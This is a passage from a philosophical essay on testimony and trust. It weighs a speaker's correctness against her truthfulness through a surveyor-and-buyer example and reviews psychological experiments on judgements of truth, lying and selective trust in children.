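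Jennifer Lackey turns this into a dilemma, which Miranda Fricker discusses. If an assurance by itself gives a listener a reason to believe, so does a liar's assurance, which is absurd. If it gives a reason only when the listener already has good grounds to think the speaker competent and sincere, the reason seems to come entirely from those grounds. Lackey also imagines that Earl eavesdrops as Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair with an intern. Ben has assured only Kate, but if Earl knows as much about Ben as she does, he seems to have as good a reason to believe the story.

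Miranda Fricker replies that the assurance view was never meant to show that we may believe strangers. She gives the example of a dentist who picks up his drill and remarks that he really is qualified, which would worry most patients. But if a patient already has good reason to trust her dentist, and he tells her that a wisdom tooth is coming through, Fricker thinks his commitment gives the patient a further reason to believe it, beyond those that already permitted her to.

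This further reason could come from the speaker's knowledge that she will have to answer for what she says. Nickel describes how this knowledge can make people more careful to say only what they can justify. Suppose B says what she thinks 90 per cent of the time in conversation but 95 per cent of the time in a signed report. Her signed reports are then correct 86 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for what she says in conversation. That is a good reason to ask for her signature, but it is ordinary evidence of how often she is right. Earl can use this kind of evidence too, because Ben had to be careful if he knew that Kate might hold him to his story.

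Hinchman has another reply, which Nickel illustrates with leftovers in a refrigerator. Henrik wants to know whether they are still edible, and he learns from a brain scanner that his friend Serena believes they are. That may not help him, because she may be less fussy than he is, or he may have just had food poisoning. If he asks her, she can allow for his standards in her answer, so being told something can be more useful than reading the speaker's mind. Nickel adds that Serena may even rightly assure Henrik of something she does not believe, if she knows that it meets his standards. A strict surveyor might likewise call a roof "sound" for a buyer who needs it to last ten years, although she would use the word herself only for one that would last forty. But the buyer needs her to believe that the roof will last ten years, since her answer is good because it truthfully answers the question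 he meant to ask.

None of these replies gives the buyer a reason to sign beyond those in a full account of the probabilities. The assurance view has a stronger case about what he may do afterwards. Suppose he takes down the boarding, finds that the roof is sound, and then learns that the surveyor thought it was rotten and lied for a fee. He is about to emigrate and will never hire her again, so her belief does not affect any decision he has left to make about roofs or surveyors. He can still complain that she gave him her word in bad faith. Someone who holds the purely evidential view can accept this complaint. He will say that lying is wrong, as breaking a promise is, but that this does not show that an assurance is a special kind of reason to believe something.

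### The character of the speaker

Peet thinks a listener can take a speaker at her word even when she has assured him of nothing. Following David Owens, he gives the example of a private diary. Suppose the buyer finds the surveyor's private notebook, in which she has written that the roof is sound. She did not write it for him, so he has no right to complain if it is wrong. But he can still believe her, as Earl can believe Ben, instead of treating the note as he would a reading from a damp meter.

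On Peet's account, taking someone at her word means thinking that her statement is correct and that it is correct because of her character as a speaker. He uses "character" to mean the values and commitments behind what she says on that occasion, such as how much she cares about the truth and how responsibly she forms her beliefs. She shows what he calls poor testimonial worth if the same character could lead her to say something false in a similar case.

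He illustrates this with two women, Samantha and Bamantha, who each tell a neighbour that their own brother has never had a car accident. Neither has any reason to believe this, or cares whether it is true. Samantha's statement is false because her brother has had an accident. Bamantha's is correct, but only by luck, and she showed the same disregard for the truth as Samantha. By contrast, a careful surveyor who is often misled through no fault of her own keeps her good character even though her reports become unreliable, just as an archer is still skilled when freak gusts blow her arrows off target.

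This account explains what Bertha's parents lose when the surgeon tells them about the second lesion. They still think her statements about animals are correct, but they can no longer give her credit for getting them right.

It also limits the importance of truthfulness. Peet adds details to the story of Stella, the creationist teacher. Her pupils know that her church rejects evolution, but not whether she does. They have seen how hard she works on her lessons and how fairly she weighs evidence, so they take her word that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. If Peet is right, they can do this without assuming that she believes it. They trust her because she is committed to teaching what the evidence supports. Most speakers who say what they do not believe have no such commitment to make up for it.

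A defender of the evidential view might reply that Peet has described a good predictor of what a speaker will say. He defines poor testimonial worth by what the same character could lead a speaker to say in other cases, and this matters to a buyer who wants to know about her next report. The reply seems right about the buyer's forecasts, but whether Bamantha deserves credit for her correct statement is a judgement about what she has already done, and it doesn't require a forecast.

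### Dealing with the surveyor again

A buyer usually wants more from a surveyor than a report. He may want her to answer questions about it, tell him if she finds a mistake, warn him of dangers he did not ask about, and perhaps make decisions for him. The percentage of her past reports that were correct does not show how well she will do any of these things.

A speaker's honesty affects how much her answers to follow-up questions should raise a listener's confidence. Surveyor A always says what she thinks and B sometimes lies, but they are correct equally often. Suppose that each has judged the roof twice, by eye and with a damp meter, and that the two methods are equally accurate and their mistakes independent. She has said "sound" based on what she saw, and the buyer now asks what the meter readings suggest. If A says "sound" again, his confidence that the roof is sound should rise from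 82 to 95 per cent. If B does, it should rise only to 89 per cent, assuming that she lies about either both judgements or neither, because if her first answer was a lie, her second will be too.

Here truthfulness matters as a predictor, which the evidential view can fully explain. The assurance view adds that the surveyor owes the buyer an answer. Nickel points to what philosophers call epistemic buck-passing. If a mortgage lender doubts that the roof is sound, the buyer can say that his surveyor told him so and leave the surveyor to defend the claim. Some defenders of the assurance view argue that an evidential view cannot explain this, because it makes each listener responsible for his own use of the evidence. An evidentialist can reply that the buyer sends the lender to the surveyor because the surveyor has the notes. But that does not explain why she would be at fault if she refused to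 answer. To explain that, the evidentialist would have to appeal to what she committed to when she took the job or wrote the report.

If she did not believe the report, she can defend it only by inventing reasons or by giving someone else's. Stella could openly give someone else's by pointing to her library books. At this stage, the buyer needs a truthful account of where the statement came from, even if the speaker does not believe the statement.

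A surveyor may also discover that she was wrong. Suppose that each surveyor discovers one in three of her honest mistakes before the sale and always reports them, but never admits to a lie. If the buyer has heard nothing more from A by the day he signs, he should be 87 per cent sure that the roof is sound, up from 82. With B, he should be a little less than 85 per cent sure, because half of her false reports are lies, which she already knew were false and will not correct.

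An evidentialist would compare a surveyor's correction to a manufacturer's recall of faulty damp meters, which also protects buyers without anyone having to trust a meter. He would add that her willingness to admit a mistake is evidence about her later reports. But the buyer's response also matters. Baier observes that trust can break down quickly when one person never forgives and the other resents all criticism. If the buyer dismisses his surveyor for every honest mistake, she has a reason to hide the next one. He should therefore treat an honest mistake differently from a lie, even if they cost him the same.

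Some people who say something they believe is false later make it true instead of retracting it. In another of Peet's examples, Max tells an acquaintance that he will be at a party, although he intends to stay at home. He then feels so ashamed that he decides to go. The philosophers and linguists Peet asked disagreed about whether Max had lied. Peet suggests that they were judging his character over different periods, since he was being deceptive when he spoke but behaved well over the evening as a whole. If a surveyor falsely told a buyer that she planned to photograph the rafters on Monday, and then did so out of shame, the buyer would have reason to remember both that she was deceptive and that she did what she had said she would.

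A truthful speaker may not volunteer a warning. Suppose that one boiler in twenty is dangerous and that a surveyor would notice six in ten of the dangerous ones while in the house to look at the roof. If she would mention a dangerous boiler without being asked, her silence should lower the buyer's probability of danger from 5 per cent to about 2. If she only answers questions, her silence should leave it at 5 per cent, even if she has never said anything she did not believe. He needs her to share his purpose, as Craig's informant does, but he also needs her to be truthful, because a rival's agent might volunteer a false warning to frighten him away from a good house.

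A defender of the evidential view can treat the surveyor's readiness to warn the buyer as one more rate to estimate, and might also point out that a smoke alarm gives warnings without being asked and has no good will. But the alarm responds only to the danger it was made for, whereas a surveyor can recognise a danger that neither she nor the buyer had thought about. She also has to judge which warnings are her business. Baier says she would be grateful to a stranger in a library who pushed her out of the way of falling books, but not to one who seized her from behind to teach her to be more careful. Similarly, the buyer would probably want a warning about his boiler, but not advice on whether to move to the country.

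When he delegates a decision, he may get no statement to weigh. Suppose he goes abroad and lets the surveyor decide whether to replace the rafters. If both surveyors always acted on their judgement, he would do better with B, whose judgement is better than A's. Choosing B might be reasonable if she lies only for sellers and no seller is involved. But if builders can also pay her to act against her judgement one time in ten, her decisions will be right no more often than A's, and he will not be there to question them.

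Baier thinks that trusting someone usually involves leaving them this kind of discretion. Even a child who takes a letter to the postbox may have to decide what to do if the box is sealed. The trusted person may abuse this discretion and pass off the result as an honest mistake. Baier therefore holds that we also trust people not to mislead us about how they have used it.

An evidentialist would say that the buyer is still only estimating probabilities, now about the surveyor's decisions instead of her statements, and that he could replace trust with payments and inspections. He could, but he would save little by delegating if he had to inspect every rafter, and to pay her according to the outcome he would have to find out what the outcome was. Miranda Fricker's account suggests that constant checking may also weaken the surveyor's motivation if she acts well partly because he trusts her.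 The evidentialist can include that effect in the estimates, which would give the buyer an evidential reason to trust her. But once the builders have put the boarding back, estimates alone cannot give him her account of what she did. If nobody will take the boarding down again, he has to depend on her to tell him the truth.

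## How people weigh correctness against truthfulness in experiments

Philosophers and economists mostly ask how a listener should judge a speaker who is correct but untruthful, or truthful but wrong. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have studied how people do judge such speakers. They usually tell participants the facts, what the speaker said and what she believed or wanted, then ask whether the statement was true, whether she lied or how credible she is. A buyer should judge as the participants do only if it would help him predict which of a speaker's later statements will be correct, and some of their judgements would help him much more than others.

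### Calling a claim false because of its source

*The intentions of information sources can affect what information people think qualifies as true* (Handley-Miner, Pope and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies in which 1,181 participants made 16,248 judgements. In the first, 672 American Republicans and Democrats each read six real scientific findings, each paired with an invented news report. Every report followed logically from its finding but was slanted to suit one of the parties. For example, one finding was that unsafe abortion causes between 4.7 and 13.2 per cent of maternal deaths worldwide each year. The report on it said that abortion was killing mothers and gave only the higher figure. Participants rated how much the news outlet was trying to mislead its audience, and said whether they would call the report true or false if the finding was correct.

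The more participants thought an outlet was trying to mislead, the more likely they were to call its report false. The correlation was −0.56, and the pattern held for supporters of both parties and for every outlet. But the correlation does not show which judgement came first. Participants might have decided that a report was false and then concluded that the outlet meant to mislead.

In the second study, the researchers therefore stated the source's intention themselves. In one of 24 short stories, a journalist learns that 463 people attended a politician's rally and reports that 500 did. Some of the 509 participants read that he was trying to inform the public accurately, and others that he was trying to inflate the politician's popularity. In another version of each story, the source gives an unrounded figure slightly closer to the truth, such as 499. All the reported figures were wrong,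 and participants knew by how much.

The odds that a participant would call a figure true were about 13 times as high when the source meant to inform as when the source meant to deceive. For example, if 20 per cent of people called a deceiver's figure true, about 77 per cent would call an informer's figure true. Participants were also more likely to accept rounded figures than unrounded ones, although the rounded figures were further from the truth. This second effect is less certain, because it did not appear in three preliminary studies.

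A speaker's intention can affect what her statement means. When someone is trying to inform, "500" can mean "about 500", which fairly describes 463. But the source's intention also affected participants' judgments of figures like "499", which nobody would take as an approximation. Handley-Miner and colleagues suggest that people may use "true" and "false" partly to tell others how reliable a source is.

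Such a warning makes sense as a forecast, since a journalist who wants to make a politician look popular will probably exaggerate the next crowd too. It adds nothing to what participants already knew about this crowd. Suppose a surveyor calls a roof "sound", and the buyer checks it and finds only two slipped tiles wrong. If he then learns that the seller paid her, he has good reason not to hire her again. But if he concludes from this that her report was false, he may turn down a house he would have bought on the same report from someone else.

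The effect probably has limits. Handley-Miner and colleagues chose claims that were neither exactly right nor badly wrong, and they would not expect intentions to matter for claims at either extreme. All their participants were English-speaking American adults. In the second study, each participant saw both honest and deceptive sources, which may have made the contrast between them stronger. The researchers add that developers train language models partly on people's ratings of answers, so the models may be learning a notion of truth that depends partly on the speaker's intentions.

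### Right without good evidence

A speaker can also be right about something she was in no position to know. In *Speaker trustworthiness*, Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) tested how people respond when they learn this. Participants read statements from two witnesses to a car accident who disagreed about which car was at fault. Both witnesses identified the same man as a passenger in one of the cars, but only one was confident. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and chose whose statement they believed. They did this again after learning whether the identification was correct, and once more after learning how good the witnesses' evidence had been.

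In the first experiment, with 108 participants, both witnesses were wrong, but the passenger turned out to have an identical twin. In the second, with 109 participants, both witnesses were right, but camera footage then showed that the passenger had kept his back to them the whole time.

| What participants had learned | Credibility of the confident witness | Credibility of the unsure witness | Share who believed the confident witness |
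| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First experiment:** only the statements | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both identified the wrong man | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The passenger had an identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| **Second experiment:** only the statements | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Both identified the right man | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| They could not have seen his face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

The confident witness gained a little credibility by being right, then lost much more when participants learned that he could not have seen the man's face. When he was wrong, his rating fell steeply, but it mostly recovered when participants learned about the twin.

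Nobody told participants which witness was right about the accident, so they had something to forecast. A simple calculation shows roughly how a good forecaster would respond. Suppose half of all surveyors inspect the rafters and are right 90 per cent of the time, while the other half guess and are right 50 per cent of the time. The table shows the probability the buyer should give to a surveyor's next report being correct.

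| What the buyer knows about her last report | Probability that her next one is correct |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.70 |
| It was correct | 0.76 |
| It was correct, but she had guessed | 0.50 |
| It was wrong | 0.57 |
| It was wrong, but she had inspected the rafters | 0.90 |

The confident witness's ratings rose and fell in the same way, with one clear difference. The buyer should end up trusting the careful surveyor more than he did at the start, even though her report was wrong. Someone who mistakes a man for his identical twin has probably had a good look at his face, so by the same reasoning the confident witness should have finished above his original rating of 4.38. He finished slightly below it, which suggests that participants held an excusable mistake against him. This penalty may not be typical, since Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues found no sign of it in the 2008 experiment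 that Pozzi and Mazzarella adapted.

Both experiments used a single courtroom story, and people may think harder about evidence in court than elsewhere. They also varied the witness's confidence and evidence but not his truthfulness. A witness who confidently identifies a face he could not see may believe he saw it, or he may know he is guessing. A lawyer would want to know which, because a witness who knows he is guessing may also lie about the accident, while one who believes he saw the face is mistaken about his memory.

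### "Is it true?" and "Did she tell the truth?"

People also disagree about what to call a false statement that the speaker had good reason to believe. Ricciardi and Reuter, in *Truth and Perspective*, found that the answer depends heavily on how the question is asked. In one of their two stories, George asks Sally where Joe is. She says he is in Boston, because he told her the night before that he would have a job interview there that afternoon. Then Joe texts that the interview was cancelled and he is still in Berkeley. The other story, about a student who changes his mind about a party, has the same structure. Each of the 435 participants read one story and answered one of six questions about it.

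| Question | Answered "yes" |
| --- | --- |
| Did Sally speak in a true way about the subject matter? | 90% |
| Has Sally said the truth? | 74% |
| Is Sally's answer true? | 41% |
| Is it true what Sally said? | 40% |
| Is the statement enclosed within quotation marks true? | 17% |
| Is it true that Joe is in Boston? | 3% |

These participants had all correctly said where Joe really was, so they were not confused about the facts. Of those who answered "yes", 76 per cent said they had taken the speaker's perspective, compared with 16 per cent of those who answered "no". The "yes" group also gave more weight to whether she was honest. In earlier experiments, people split about equally on whether a speaker's answer was true, and researchers have found a similar split in German and Mandarin.

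Ricciardi and Reuter consider four explanations. "True" may have a second meaning, something like "justified by what the speaker knew". The word may always be relative to somebody's information, and the question may prompt people to use the speaker's information. People may stretch the word to avoid being unfair to an honest speaker. Or they may unconsciously replace "true" with "truthful".

Whichever is right, the people who said "yes" had noticed something useful for predicting what Sally will say next. She relied on a good source, and interviews are rarely cancelled at the last minute, so her mistake gives little reason to doubt her in future. But if a buyer checking a surveyor's references asks her former clients whether she told them the truth, some may say yes even though their roofs leaked. He would learn more by asking whether their roofs turned out as she described, and then whether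 they have any reason to think she was hiding something.

The wording may also help explain a conflict over what people think a speaker should say. In one experiment from Turri's *The test of truth*, Maria keeps a very accurate list of her watches. A guest asks whether she owns a certain Rolex, and it is on the list. Turri asked some participants about a version in which the list was right, and others about one in which it was wrong. Across his six studies, nearly everyone thought a speaker with good evidence for an assertion should make it if it was true, but most thought she should not make it if it was false.

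Markus Kneer found the opposite in experiments that Pozzi and Mazzarella describe. His participants judged it acceptable to assert something false if the speaker believed it and had good evidence, but not if her evidence was poor. He has since replicated these results in the United States, Germany and Japan. Turri's explanation for results like these is that people tend to describe someone who breaks a rule blamelessly as not having broken it. Another possibility is that participants who know the list is wrong take "Should Maria tell her guest?" as a request for advice, and base their advice on information she lacks.

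Kneer's participants have the better rule for a buyer choosing a surveyor. Maria's list will probably be right next time, whereas a surveyor who asserts things on poor evidence will often be wrong. These probabilities would support the rule even if every participant had disagreed with it. Majority opinions that reverse when the question changes are a poor guide to how anyone should decide. Even consistent agreement would not be enough, since widespread beliefs about how liars behave are mostly mistaken.

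### Does a lie have to be false?

Researchers have disagreed for a decade about what ordinary people would say of Ibbieta, who told his interrogators the truth by accident. Turri and Turri, in *The Truth about Lying* (2015), tested a similar story. Federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. He thinks she is at her brother's house, so to mislead them he says she is at the grocery store, and she is. In their first experiment, with 170 participants, 78 per cent of those who read this story said that he had lied or had not told the truth. Only 8 per cent said the same after reading a version in which he tried to help the agents and sent them to her brother's house by mistake.

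So participants seemed to care much more about what Jacob believed than about where Mary was. But Turri and Turri suspected some were answering from his point of view, or calling him a liar to show disapproval. They gave 167 new participants more answers to choose from. Of those who read about the accidentally correct statement, 88 per cent now said Jacob had tried to tell a lie but failed, and only two of 41 said he had succeeded. In a third experiment, with 80 participants, 10 per cent said he "actually did lie" when his statement was correct, compared with 90 per cent when it was false. Turri and Turri concluded that a lie has to be false.

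Alex Wiegmann, Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann replied in 2016 that these options make little sense to anyone who thinks a lie only has to be something the speaker disbelieves. On that view, a person who tries to lie almost always does. Participants who held it might have chosen "failed" to indicate that Jacob's statement was true. Wiegmann and his colleagues repeated the experiments but mentioned in each option that the statement had turned out to be true, so nobody needed to choose "failed" to indicate this. Then 72 per cent of participants in one experiment and 81 per cent in the other said he had lied.

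Turri and Turri tried again in 2021 with a story about Karen, who wrongly believes that her children swam in a neighbour's pool and tells him that they did not. Offered two answers, 74 per cent of participants chose the one on which she thought she had lied but had not. The same objection applies to this wording as before, because it presupposes that a person could be wrong about whether she had lied.

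The evidence on the whole supports Wiegmann and his colleagues. When researchers simply ask whether the speaker lied, large majorities say yes. For example, Linda Coleman and Paul Kay reported in 1981 that 50 of 68 people said a girl lied when she claimed to be ill to avoid a test and then turned out to have measles. Marsili asked people about insincere promises in *Lying by promising* and also found evidence that a lie need not be false. Still, so many people accept the description "failed lie" that they probably expect a typical lie to be false.

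A listener can decide whether to believe Jacob in future without settling this. In the first experiment, 98 per cent of those who read about his accidentally correct statement agreed that he had meant to deceive the agents, and the agents should remember that if they question him again. They should not conclude that he is unreliable in general, because he lied to protect a friend and would presumably have told the truth to anyone who wanted to help her.

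If "failed lie" sounds milder than "lie", the term is a misleading guide to how far to trust the speaker in future. Jacob was both mistaken and willing to deceive, like the surveyor who mistook old stains for rot and hid them.

### Helpers, tricksters and kind liars

Children have to decide whom to believe before they can check much for themselves. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* notes that preschool children are more willing to learn from someone who has been accurate before. Shiri Einav and Elizabeth Robinson found in 2011 that, from the age of four, children also consider whether that person needed help. They were more likely to believe someone who had answered correctly alone than someone equally accurate who had always needed help. This preference makes sense if the helper may not be there next time, since the person who needed help might then get the answer wrong.

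Testing whether children care about a speaker's intentions is harder, because people who mean to help usually give better advice. Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman (2011), in *The Development of Distrust*, showed 90 children aged three to five some advisers who were happy to give correct advice about where a sticker was hidden, and others who were happy to give incorrect advice. Three-year-olds tended to believe both kinds. A child who believed only the helpers might have been responding to their intentions or to their accuracy.

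Liu, Vanderbilt and Heyman separated correctness from truthfulness in a 2013 study by varying the adviser's intention and the outcome of the advice independently. Handley-Miner and colleagues cite the study as evidence that children of five and six are less inclined to believe someone who has previously tried to deceive than someone who has tried to inform.

These children were forecasting well if the adviser's intention was likely to stay the same. If two advisers each know which of two boxes holds a prize nine times in ten, the one who tries to help will be right 90 per cent of the time and the one who tries to deceive only 10 per cent, as with surveyor B. A single occasion when the helper is wrong by mistake, or the deceiver is right by mistake, changes little. Even if it showed that both advisers' beliefs about the prize were right only 60 per cent of the time, the helper would still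 be right 60 per cent of the time and the deceiver 40 per cent. The deceiver would be the better guide only if the advisers' beliefs were wrong more often than right.

In some situations, a correct statement should reassure a child very little. *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children aged 3–6* (2025) reports a field experiment in which a stranger gave children accurate or inaccurate information and researchers observed whether they would leave with the stranger. Accuracy made a significant difference, especially to the older children, and most five- and six-year-olds refused to go when the information was wrong. They were right to refuse, but accurate information is a poor reason to go, because an abductor can take care to get the facts right, like the rival's agent who gave the property investor good advice about garages. The experiment did not vary the stranger's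 apparent intentions, but it found that children who had learned about trafficking were more selective about whom they trusted.

Adults sometimes trust a liar more than someone who tells an unwelcome truth. Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer (2015) studied lies that benefit the person who hears them. Participants who had experienced or observed such a lie became more willing to pass money to the liar in a game where getting any back depended on the liar's generosity. But such lies reduced trust in a second game, where participants chose whether to rely on what the liar told them or verify it.

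Both responses make sense because they predict different things. A kind liar will probably go on being kind, and will probably also go on saying false things when the truth would hurt. The father who would have told his mother that her grandson was well, whatever the boy's condition, might be an excellent person to look after her savings, but she would have to ask someone else how the boy was.
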